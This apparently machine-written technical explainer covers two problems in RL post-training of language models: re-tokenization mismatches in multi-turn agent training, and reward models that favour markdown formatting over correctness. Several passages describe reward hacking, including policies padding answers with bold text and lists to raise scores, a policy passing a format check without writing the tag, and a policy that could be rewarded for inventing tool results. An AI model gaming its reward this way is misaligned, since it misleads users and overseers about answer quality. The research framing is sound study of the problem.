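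In the example, the policy generates its second response after reading the rewritten version of the first. If the agent then finds the failing test, the trainer has to reinforce both responses. A trainer that encodes the final text will raise the probability of the tokens `hav` and `ing`, which the policy never generated.

### How the importance ratio goes wrong

Trainers often use rollouts from slightly older weights, or take several update steps on the same rollouts. They correct for the difference with the importance ratio:

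importance ratio = token's probability under the current weights / its probability under the weights that sampled it

If the weights haven't changed, the ratio should be 1 for every token. The table gives invented numbers for a trainer that reads the sampling probabilities from the rollout's records but computes the current probabilities on the re-encoded text.

| Token sampled | Token in the trainer's version | Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio |
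|---|---|---|---|---|
| `h` | `hav` | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| `aving` | `ing` | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| ` read` | ` read` | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The weights are the same throughout. In the first two rows, the trainer compares different tokens. In the last row, the token is right, but the policy's probability for it has changed because the preceding tokens are different. Yang and colleagues point out that one displaced token affects every position after it.

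GRPO and PPO usually clip the ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. The upper limit stops a token from gaining further probability once its ratio exceeds 1.2, but it doesn't limit the update when the advantage is negative. `hav` would therefore get no update after a successful rollout and four times the normal downward push after a failed one. The ratio of 4 here comes from a bookkeeping error, whereas it would normally mean that the policy had become four times as likely to produce the token.

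Some trainers compute both probabilities in the ratio on the re-encoded text. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, so a developer who monitors only the ratio would miss that the update still applies to tokens the policy never sampled.

### How much damage re-tokenization does

Zong and colleagues tried to reproduce Tree-GRPO, an earlier method for training agents, using its published code. On Qwen3 models, training was unstable across multiple runs and often collapsed very early. The code decoded each response to text, added the tool's output and tokenized the whole history again before the update. Zong and colleagues changed the code to keep the token IDs that the policy had sampled. After this change, the size of the updates and the randomness of the policy's output stayed steady throughout training on Qwen3-4B, with no sign of collapse.

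They conclude that re-tokenization was the main cause. The comparison supports keeping the sampled tokens, but it consists of training curves for one model and doesn't show how many tokens changed or whether the text changed too.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much an update changes when the tokens change but the text does not. They computed one update on a batch of responses as sampled and another on the same responses with some tokens split in two. They then divided the distance between these updates by the distance between updates on two different batches. A ratio of 1 would mean that splitting the tokens changes the update as much as using a different batch.

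For a small Qwen2.5 model learning three-digit addition, splitting one token in 25 gave 0.556, and splitting about a third of the tokens gave 0.945. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up during training. An update is therefore very sensitive to re-tokenization, but ordinary re-encoding changes far fewer tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded responses from four models, at most 0.08% of the tokens changed in any setting. The smallest share they had split on purpose was nearly 40 times as large.

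They also trained a model on a fixed set of responses to grade-school mathematics problems, either with the tokens as sampled or with a tenth of them split into smaller tokens. Training on the sampled tokens gave higher accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs of runs. The average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Since the effect of splitting a tenth of the tokens is so uncertain, changing fewer than one in a thousand seems unlikely to make a run collapse.

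The Qwen3 results make the two studies harder to reconcile. Re-encoding changed at most 0.39% of Qwen3 responses in any setting, compared with up to 5.2% for the small Qwen2.5 model. Yet Tree-GRPO collapsed on Qwen3, while Zong and colleagues could report Tree-GRPO results on a larger Qwen2.5 model.

Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. Dong and Qin sampled single responses of at most 200 tokens, before any RL, and excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Zong and colleagues' agents could make up to six tool calls and generate about 6,000 tokens, so a change early in the rollout has more text to affect. Unusual token splits may also become more frequent during RL, in which case the audit would underestimate how often they occur in training.

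The text in the Tree-GRPO runs may also have changed. Dong and Qin's measurements don't cover such changes, but in the cases they constructed, reapplying a chat template preserved the text in only two of six, and reformatting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. Deleting a think block changes the policy's context far more than splitting "having" into different tokens. Zong and colleagues describe the two versions in their runs as equivalent text, so this explanation needs testing. Logging which tokens changed at each turn, and whether the text changed too, would do this.

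Evidence from a larger model is also ambiguous, because Yang and colleagues did not test their two corrections separately. One correction kept the sampled tokens. The other was for their mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and it made training use the same subnetworks as sampling. Together, the corrections reduced the average difference between a token's log-probability in sampling and in training from 0.021 to 0.013, or from about 2% of the token's probability to 1.3%.

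### Why storing the tokens isn't enough

Token-in, token-out is developers' term for keeping the sampled token IDs. In the example, a trainer with stored IDs would put `h` and `aving` back into the first response. But the policy generated its second response from a prompt containing `hav` and `ing`, so the restored sequence places that response after a prompt the policy never received. He et al. warn that this kind of repair introduces its own mismatch.

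The terminal agent's training code makes such repairs. It first checks whether the stored tokens exactly match the start of the next prompt, then allows small differences at the boundary between turns. If the tokens still differ but the response's text is the same, it adds the response as sampled. Yang and colleagues audited 1,402 samples and found no re-encoded tokens among the tokens that the update acts on. This result doesn't cover the context, so a later response may still be trained with a slightly different history from the one the policy was given.

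Agent Lightning avoids the problem by joining two turns only when their tokens match exactly. Otherwise it starts a new training sample, which preserves the real prompt but means processing much of the history again. In a coding experiment, only 36% of rollouts stayed in one piece, and the average rollout became 2.4 samples. (Re-tokenization was not the only possible reason, since a harness can also split a rollout when it summarizes the history or starts a second agent.)

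Splitting rollouts into multiple samples can distort the group mean. Suppose one rollout earns a reward of 1 and becomes three samples, while another earns 0 and remains one sample. The mean reward is 0.5 over rollouts but 0.75 over samples. Before any scaling, using the sample mean lowers the successful rollout's advantage from +0.5 to +0.25 and the failed one's from −0.5 to −0.75.

He et al. therefore recommend the mean over rollouts. In their experiment, this change alone lowered the best validation score from 35.0% to 33.1%. The score rose to 38.2% when they also averaged the loss within each rollout, so that long rollouts didn't dominate the update. The mean over rollouts is easier to justify, but these results don't show that it helps by itself.

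### Letting the server control the tokens

A better solution is to make the policy read the stored tokens in the first place. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that does this with a server between the agent and the model:

1. On the first turn, the server applies the chat template and tokenizes the prompt.
2. After the response, it stores the exact tokens of both, along with the response's log-probabilities.
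3. On the next turn, the agent sends its full history as ordinary messages, and the server looks for the longest part that matches what it has stored.
4. The server reuses the stored tokens for that part and tokenizes only the new messages.
5. The trainer receives the whole sequence and leaves out of the loss any tokens that the policy didn't generate.

In the example, the policy would read `h` and `aving` in its second turn, and the trainer would use the same tokens. The tokens need no later repair, and the agent's code can keep working with text.

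The server still has to check whether a message in the agent's history matches the one it stored. The strictest setting compares the role, text, reasoning and tool calls, so the comparison fails if the harness drops old reasoning. The server then rejects the request or starts a separate branch, depending on its settings. A looser setting ignores differences in how the harness formats a tool call's inputs, such as the space after a colon.

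The loosest setting compares only the role and the visible text, which is often empty when the agent calls a tool. Two different calls can then count as the same message, and the server keeps the stored one. No error message appears, and the training history may contain a call that the agent never made. A developer should use the strictest setting that the harness can pass.

RadixArk runs two checks before it supports a new model family. The first confirms, without running the model, that adding a turn never changes the tokens of earlier turns. The second repeats this with a live model, because a template that passes the first check can still fail once a parser has processed real output. For models outside the supported families, Miles uses a generic method and warns that the tokens may differ from those of the official template.

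### A different template after training

Preserving the sampled tokens during training can create a mismatch with deployment. The policy learns to continue a history that contains its earlier responses exactly as it generated them, but a production server may rebuild that history from messages, with different spacing or without the earlier reasoning.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models for coding agents, warns that a missing newline or trailing space can significantly degrade a model in deployment, but gives no figures for such small differences. The low score of DeepSeek-Math-7B under Qwen's template, discussed earlier, suggests how much a completely unfamiliar template can matter, though other differences may have contributed.

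Poolside added a check to its RL code to prevent this. After every response, the code renders the conversation with the production template, but inserts the policy's responses exactly as sampled. The result must be identical to the decoded text from the rollout. A missing newline between a tool result and the next response would make the check fail as soon as it appeared.

Poolside says this eliminates the risk of a mismatch at deployment. The check covers the role markers, tool results and spacing around the responses, but inserting the responses unchanged bypasses the code that would normally rebuild them from parsed messages. If production uses that code, it could still reformat a tool call. The check also compares text, so it can't detect when "having" is split into different tokens. Rendering the conversation again with the exact production settings and comparing the tokens would catch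 both problems. Poolside avoids one common difference by keeping all earlier reasoning in the history.

Verma describes format errors that appear at evaluation but not in training, a symptom that fits a template mismatch. The repair to Open-R1's check shows how this could happen. If the training template supplies the opening think tag and the reward function restores it before checking the response, the policy can get a perfect format score without ever writing the tag. If the evaluation template then leaves the tag out, every response may lack it.

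According to a comment in the Open-R1 thread, a distilled model typically reverts to the format of the model it was trained from if the prompt lacks the opening tag. A developer can check for a prompt mismatch by giving the same conversation to the training and evaluation software and comparing the prompt tokens. If the tokens are identical, the problem has another cause, possibly constrained decoding that was used during training but not evaluation.

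### Markers and tool results that the policy writes itself

A policy may also write a marker for the user's turn and continue the conversation alone, or invent a tool result. Template drift doesn't cause this. The record of sampled tokens shows whether the marker or result came from the policy or from the software.

Zong and colleagues train search agents whose responses include the search engine's text between result tags. The trainer leaves this text out of the loss because the policy didn't generate it. If the policy wrote the tags and a made-up passage itself, the passage would count as its own output. A correct final answer would then reinforce making up search results, unless the reward function also checked that a search had taken place.

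In a milder case of a policy writing markers, a few responses in Dong and Qin's audit spelled out a special token in ordinary tokens. Dong and Qin left these responses out of their counts. If the software re-encodes such a response with a tokenizer that recognizes special tokens in text, the characters could become a real marker. If that marker ends a turn, the re-encoded response would contain a turn boundary that the policy never generated. The models produced these responses before the study's own training, so the responses don't show whether RL makes the behaviour more common.

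A parser bug can also look exactly like a model misusing its special tokens. Poolside found that the open-source parsers it had adopted were written to receive one token at a time. When several arrived together, the parser could discard whatever followed a marker, such as the closing think tag. Poolside had to fix the parser rather than the model. Penalizing the policy for these errors would have discouraged correct responses.

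## Headers, lists and bold text: how preference training comes to reward them

Markdown is a set of plain-text marks for layout. A hash sign makes a header, double asterisks make bold text, and a hyphen starts a list item. A response with far too much markup can still display correctly, so checks for tags, boxes or JSON would not detect a short question answered with three headers and a dozen bullet points.

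The incentive to add markup mostly comes from reward models, although Tang and colleagues saw structured formatting emerge in Ring-Zero without one.

### One answer in two layouts

Suppose a user asks why a bread dough didn't rise, and a model answers in prose:

```
The kitchen was probably too cold. Yeast works slowly in the
cold, so leave the dough longer instead of adding more yeast.
```

Here is the same answer as bullets:

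```
**Likely cause:** a cold kitchen
- Yeast works slowly in the cold
- Leave the dough longer
- Don't add more yeast
```

The content is nearly the same, although the bullets omit "so", which showed why waiting should help. Raters rarely see pairs this closely matched. More often, the bulleted response also contains something extra, such as advice to check the yeast's use-by date. If the rater chooses that response, the label doesn't record why.

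Reward models usually learn from these labels through the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers response 1 to response 2) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two responses and σ is the logistic function. The table gives the scores under two explanations of the rater's choice.

| Response | If the extra advice is worth 1 | If the bullets are worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0 | 0 |
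| Bullets | 0 | 1 |
| Prose with extra advice | 1 | 0 |
| Bullets with extra advice | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the first and last responses can't distinguish the two explanations, because both give the last response a probability of σ(1), or 73%, of winning. The reward model needs comparisons that involve the middle two responses.

Training can also turn a mild preference into a consistent one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that attributed this entirely to the list would score a list 0.64 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.655/0.345, and so would score the response with the list higher in every otherwise identical pair. A policy could then maximize its reward by always using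 lists, although annotators chose the response without a list more than a third of the time.

GRPO reinforces the hyphens and asterisks along with the rest of a high-scoring response, so the policy doesn't have to discover this rule. Bullets are also easy to add to almost any response, while good extra advice about dough requires some knowledge of baking.

### Seven patterns

Earlier research on such biases had focused on length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure".

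In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models, the preferred response averaged 192 words and the rejected one 160. In 170,000 judgments by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose responses with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. Preferred and rejected responses differed less in a dataset where GPT-4 had rated qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately.

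As in the bread example, the longer or more heavily formatted responses behind these statistics may also have been better in other ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore built 200 controlled pairs for each pattern except length. They took seven chat models' responses that contained the pattern, removed it, and had GPT-4 and six open preference models compare the two versions. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

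| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Pairwise model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
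| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

(Some figures disagree with the paper's appendix. The counts there give GPT-4 71% for lists and Zephyr 82%.)

Bold text has the most consistent effect, with six of the seven judges preferring it in at least three quarters of the pairs. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, was neutral about lists but preferred bold text 98% of the time. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove biases. It had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

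A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a pattern, not how strongly. GPT-4 could declare a tie, and did so for 53% of the list pairs. Most of the reward models never tied, so even a tiny difference in score counted as a full win. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, which assumes that the layout has no value to the reader. They did not have people judge these pairs.

They also give two examples in which formatting reversed GPT-4's preference. In one, GPT-4 preferred response B to response A on a trigonometry question, but preferred A once its headings were bold. Both responses had the right answer, so the example doesn't show formatting leading GPT-4 to prefer a wrong one. In the other example, the formatted version also omits a sentence, so the versions differ in more than layout.

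### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data a reward model needs to learn such a preference. They started with 71,600 preference pairs and removed every pair that contained the pattern under study. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses were identical except that the preferred one had the pattern, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting data.

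| Share of biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the full 71,600 pairs, 0.7% is about 500 pairs and 0.14% is about 100. The 57.5% in the first row suggests that a preference for bold text can arise without any bold text in the preference data, but with 200 test pairs, that figure is only just outside the range expected by chance.

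So few biased pairs were enough likely because the two responses in each pair differ only in the pattern. The reward model can fit the label only by scoring the pattern higher, and the rest of the data contained no example where the pattern lost. In ordinary data, some responses with lists lose to prose, so the same 500 pairs would probably have less influence. The experiment shows how easily a reward model can learn a preference that nothing in its data contradicts, but not that a biased 1% is enough in every dataset.

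### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to choose between responses and to train policies. Best-of-*n* sampling does this choosing without training the policy, which generates *n* responses from which the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. With the reward model that had learned both preferences, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as *n* grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without biased pairs.

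They compared PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In offline DPO, the pairs come from the starting model. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses in each of three rounds and the reward model labels them. All the runs in the table started from the same fine-tuned model. The two reference models come from other teams, which used reward models trained on ordinary preference data.

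| Model | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Reference model, iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| Reference model, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Markup increased most when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 pairs produced about as much bias as offline DPO on 60,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods let the policy explore and find which responses the reward model scores highly, and that changing the format is usually easier than improving the content.

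The reference models ended up with similar amounts of markup, so this result doesn't require planted biased pairs. The win rates rose too, but they are weak evidence of better content because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had preferred bold text in 89.5% of the controlled pairs. The published win rates correct for length but not for markup.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies test whether formatting can outweigh correctness. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The correct response has the richer style in Easy comparisons, both have the same style in Normal ones, and the incorrect response has the richer style in Hard ones. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six reward models with 8 billion parameters and a smaller one based on Gemma. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated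 Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports a test of a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six 8B models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B (lowest on Hard of the six) | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| GRM-Gemma2 2B | 87.6% | 68.2% | 39.1% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

On the Hard comparisons, the average 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model, which led a popular ranking of reward models as of December 2025, did barely better.

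Length is also a cause, because style in RM-Bench includes both length and markdown. When Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing correction for length alone to the FsfairX reward model, its Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% and its Easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Longer responses may also have more markup, so correcting for length can remove part of the effect of markup too. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of markdown more specifically by switching off ten internal features that respond to it. The average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy in their six models shrank from 42 points to about 30.

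Shinoda and colleagues also give an example with two responses about autumn leaves. One offers a false explanation based on an invented "autumn hormone" but uses bold text and several paragraphs. The other gives the correct explanation in two plain sentences. FsfairX scores the false response slightly higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. If these were the only two responses in a group, GRPO's normalization would turn this tiny difference into the same advantages as a large one.

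Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how much markup affects a reward model's scores. They trained six policies with 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps, after which the average response had about 16.5 headers and bold passages combined, plus 15.5 list markers. They then deleted only markup from 18,537 responses and scored them again.

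| Deleted | Fall in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| List markers | 0.03 |
| Headers and bold text | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.49 |

A response that loses its list markers keeps most of its advantage as long as its headers and bold text remain. Deleting the list markers together with the headers and bold text lowers the score by 2.4 times the sum of the separate effects. Tests that remove one pattern at a time, like those in *From Lists to Emojis*, may therefore underestimate the combined value of markup.

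*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same kind of set-up, found that 41% to 66% of the reward gained in RL did not correspond to better quality, as measured by two other reward models. These figures include every way of exploiting the reward, such as inventing details about things that don't exist, so the share due to markup is unknown.

General language models used as judges have a similar weakness. Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that these judges weighted style more heavily than factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

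### Leaderboards that correct for style

A leaderboard based on users' votes can reward markup in the same way as a reward model. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, therefore added four style features to its Bradley–Terry regression: response length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. In simplified form, the model becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + Σ *w* × style difference)

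where each style feature has its own weight *w*, which the regression estimates from the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, which corresponds to a difference of 0.41 inside the brackets. If A's extra bold text accounts for 0.41, the corrected strengths are equal.

Other leaderboards have adopted this kind of correction. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking from September 2025 that controls for length, markdown and loading time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues had found earlier that formatting and length play a significant role in how good users think a model is. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they added emojis and emotional tone to the Chatbot Arena correction.

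Zhang and colleagues used a reward model instead of votes to rerank eight models on AlpacaEval's prompts. A standard reward model ranked Llama 3.1 405B first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third. A version trained to ignore bold text and lists ranked Claude first and Llama 3.1 405B second, while Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. Markup can therefore change a ranking, at least when a reward model scores the responses.

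The correction can also err, because it is based on observed choices rather than controlled pairs. A model may use lists mainly for questions that suit them. Users would then prefer those responses for a good reason, but the regression would attribute that preference to the lists themselves and subtract their value from the model's score. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges a similar problem with its correction for tone, since a positive tone and a good answer may occur together.

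### Markup counts and the em dash hypothesis

Post-training that includes preference training does not always make a model use more markup. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B used less after post-training. The base model produced 28 headers, bullets and other pieces of markup in ten essays, and the post-trained version produced five. These counts are noisy, since the same post-trained model used markup about 3.5 times as often in another of Freeburg's tests, though still less often than the base model.

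This result suggests that post-training can reduce markup if the data favours prose. It doesn't contradict the increases that Zhang and colleagues measured, because the prompts here asked for essays, which people usually write in prose, and Meta's post-training is a different process from theirs. On the same task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 6.3 pieces of markup per 1,000 words, while the newer GPT-5.4 used none.

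Freeburg also proposes that the frequent em dashes in some models' writing are a remnant of markdown. In this account, models learn from markdown text that dashes separate units of meaning. When a user asks for plain prose, they drop headers and bullets but keep em dashes because these are also ordinary punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens this habit.

An instruction to avoid markdown removed nearly all markup from the output of the twelve models Freeburg tested, but GPT-4.1's em dashes fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words. The instruction didn't mention em dashes, so the remaining ones don't show where em dashes came from. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words with very little markup, and GPT-4o Mini produced fewer than half as many with six times as much markup. Em dashes may also come from older literature in the training data, or from raters who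 find them sophisticated. Freeburg acknowledges that the hypothesis is hard to test, because post-training can explain both a model with many em dashes and a model with none.

### When readers prefer the list

Lists serve some readers and tasks better than paragraphs do. Someone following a recipe, for example, can find the next step more easily in a numbered list. The textbook from Manning argues that style is intertwined with information, and that if preference training makes models more fun to use, that is a real benefit.

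Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They rewrote answers into pairs with similar content, one version using a list and the other using prose, and three people judged each of 100 such pairs. Reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% to 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested vague or jargon-filled answers. Retraining the reward models to discount lists raised their disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%.

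Some features of the study may have favoured lists. The questions were single sentences. The participants were experienced in rating AI output and had been told to pay close attention to formatting, which someone looking for a quick answer might not do. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that an unbiased judge would choose the list half the time.

If two responses have the same content and readers prefer the one with a list, a reward model that scores the list higher is right. If the response with the list is false and the plain one is true, scoring the list higher is a mistake for any reader who wants a correct answer, so readers' preference for lists doesn't excuse the failures on RM-Bench. A reward model can pass the first test and fail the second if it gives layout too much weight relative to correctness. Developers therefore need both tests, and measuring a reward model's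 overall preference for lists can't replace either.

Separate results for each task would also help show whether a reward model has learned when bullets are useful. For example, it might score bullets higher than prose for assembly instructions but not for a letter of condolence, or it might score them higher for both. Since people may like a layout that doesn't help them, a developer could also measure how quickly and accurately readers find a fact or follow the steps in each version.

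The amount of markup matters too. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a genuine human preference can cause problems if training amplifies it. The policies that Wang and colleagues trained averaged about 32 pieces of markup per response. The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues is not evidence that readers want that much, because its participants only compared a list with prose.

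## Taking the reward out of markdown

A developer who wants fewer bullet points could subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each one:

reward = reward model's score − α × number of list markers

Suppose α is 0.2 and the policy can answer the question about bread dough in prose, as three bullets, or with bold lead-ins, which start each line with a bold phrase instead of a bullet:

```
**Cold kitchen:** yeast works slowly in the cold.
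**More time:** leave the dough longer.
**Same yeast:** don't add more.
```

The scores in the table are invented.

| Layout | Reward model's score | List markers | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three bullets | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Three bold lead-ins | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The penalty shifts the highest reward from bullets to bold lead-ins, so the policy would learn to write something that looks much like the old list. The developer could count bold text in the penalty too, but the policy might then start each line with an emoji. The penalty also takes 2.4 points from a recipe with twelve ingredients, although readers want a list there.

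None of the experiments below tested a per-bullet penalty, so this switch is hypothetical. The nearest equivalent is a length penalty of 0.001 per character, which Shinoda and colleagues applied to two reward models. They used each penalized model to label preference pairs, then trained Gemma-2-9B on them with DPO. With the reward model GRM, the penalty made responses 22% shorter but reduced bold markers by only 14%, and exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per response. With FsfairX, bold markers fell about as much as length, and exclamation marks stayed the same. Penalizing one feature can therefore increase another, but it doesn't always.

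### What each kind of markup earns

Wang and colleagues wanted to predict what an edit to a reward model would do before running RL. They count headers and bold passages as one feature, and list markers (bullets and numbers at the start of a line) as another. They also track closing summaries, lists of resources and response length.

The average drop in score when a feature is deleted from responses, with every other character kept, measures how much that feature adds to the score. In the bulleted answer about bread, removing the bold formatting deletes the asterisks around "Likely cause" and leaves the bullets in place.

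The reward differences reported in the previous section may explain why a policy might switch from bullets to bold. Removing headers and bold text lowers the reward by 0.17 standard deviations if the list markers stay, but by about 0.46 if the markers are already gone (0.49 for all markup minus 0.03 for list markers). The second figure may be too high, because the software also joined the lines of each list into a paragraph when it deleted all markup. Some of the drop in reward could come from the missing line breaks, which bold lead-ins would keep.

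### Editing the reward model

Wang and colleagues retrained the reward model on its original 3,000 preference pairs, plus about 600 new pairs for each feature except length. Each new pair contained an original response and a version without the feature. Another 600 pairs, each with one random sentence deleted, helped keep the reward for content stable.

The labels control how much the reward model learns to favor headers. Each label is the probability that the original response should win against the same response without headers. Suppose the reward model scores the original 0.4 points higher. The matching label is σ(0.4), or 60%, and training on it should leave the difference unchanged. Lowering the difference by 4 points requires a label of σ(0.4 − 4), or about 3%, and raising it by 4 points requires σ(0.4 + 4), or about 99%.

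A control model was trained on the same pairs with unshifted labels, so the extra training can't explain a difference between it and the model trained on shifted labels. The rewards for markdown changed by less than half as much as intended, but the forecasts use the actual changes.

### Forecasting the policy's response

RL makes a response more likely if it scores above the others for the same prompt. An edit should therefore make a feature more common if responses with more of it gain reward relative to the rest:

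change in feature ≈ κ × average covariance of the feature with the change in reward

The covariance is taken within each prompt and averaged over prompts. It is positive when responses with more of the feature gain more reward. The coefficient κ depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps. The next table shows an invented edit that lowers the reward for headers.

| Response | Headers | Length in tokens | Change in reward |
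|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 600 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 300 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 400 | −0.3 |

The covariance with the change in reward is −0.5 for headers and +15 for length, so the forecast is fewer headers and longer responses, even though nobody edited the reward for length. Wang and colleagues compared this method with a forecast based only on the changes in deletion prices. That forecast can miss the increase in length because length has no deletion price.

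### Forecasts fixed before training

The experiment started from the six trained policies described in the previous section. Wang and colleagues made eight edited reward models, each of which raised or lowered the reward for headers and lists. All eight also changed the reward for summaries, and four raised the reward for resource lists. Including the control, they did nine runs from each policy, or 54 in total, of 200 steps each. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

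The researchers chose their forecasts and main analyses before the runs, including a rule that excluded edits with too many responses at the length limit. Two edits met that condition, with 48% and 30% of responses at the limit. Both had lowered the reward for headers and raised the reward for summaries.

The table shows the other six. Each result is the change relative to the control at the end of training, in standard deviations, with the forecast in brackets.

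| Header and bold price | List price | Summary price | Headers and bold | List markers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Lower | −1.45 (−0.54) | −0.19 (−0.63) | +1.28 (+0.62) |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | −1.72 (−0.82) | +1.95 (+1.92) | +1.54 (+1.17) |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | +1.02 (+1.24) | −0.30 (−0.15) | +1.18 (+1.54) |
| Higher | Lower | Higher | +0.37 (+0.71) | −0.52 (−0.48) | +0.54 (+0.72) |
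| Higher | Higher | Lower | +1.26 (+1.33) | +2.05 (+1.66) | +2.01 (+1.67) |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | +0.51 (+0.85) | +0.57 (+0.90) | +0.81 (+1.03) |

For the four kinds of content that could be deleted, the covariance forecast had the same sign across all six policies in 20 of 24 cases, and it was right in all 20. It also explained 82% of the changes in markup and length, compared with 50% for the price-based forecast. Most of that gap came from length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% of the changes and the price-based forecast explained 7%.

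These percentages somewhat overstate the forecast's accuracy, because the researchers fitted κ to the same runs. In a stricter test, they kept the fitted values and replaced the original reward model with three others, two of them from the same family but trained on more data. The forecast correctly predicted all seven consistent directions and explained 66% of the changes. It also worked when they repeated the main experiment with GRPO.

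No edit lowered the reward for one kind of markup while leaving the reward for the other unchanged, so no row shows directly whether suppressing bullets produces more bold text. Comparing all the rows gives only a rough answer. Early in training, a higher reward for lists reduced headers and bold text by 0.12 standard deviations, as expected if the policy substitutes one kind of markup for the other. But a higher reward for headers increased list markers by 0.27 standard deviations. Both effects had faded by step 200, so the evidence for substitution is weak.

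Responses became longer under all six edits, including the two that increased the reward for both kinds of markup, so the extra length can't be just a reaction to losing markup.

### What happened to quality

Wang and colleagues estimated quality with two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost correctly by their effect on this estimate, with a rank correlation of 0.89. By the end of training, the correlation was −0.77, so a developer who judged the edits after 30 steps would have chosen badly.

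All six edits ended with estimated quality 0.02 to 0.22 standard deviations below the control. The edit that reduced the reward for both kinds of markup ended 0.12 below. Part of that loss may come from the missing markup, since the stronger reward models' scores fell by 0.31 when headers and bold text were deleted, more than the original reward model's did.

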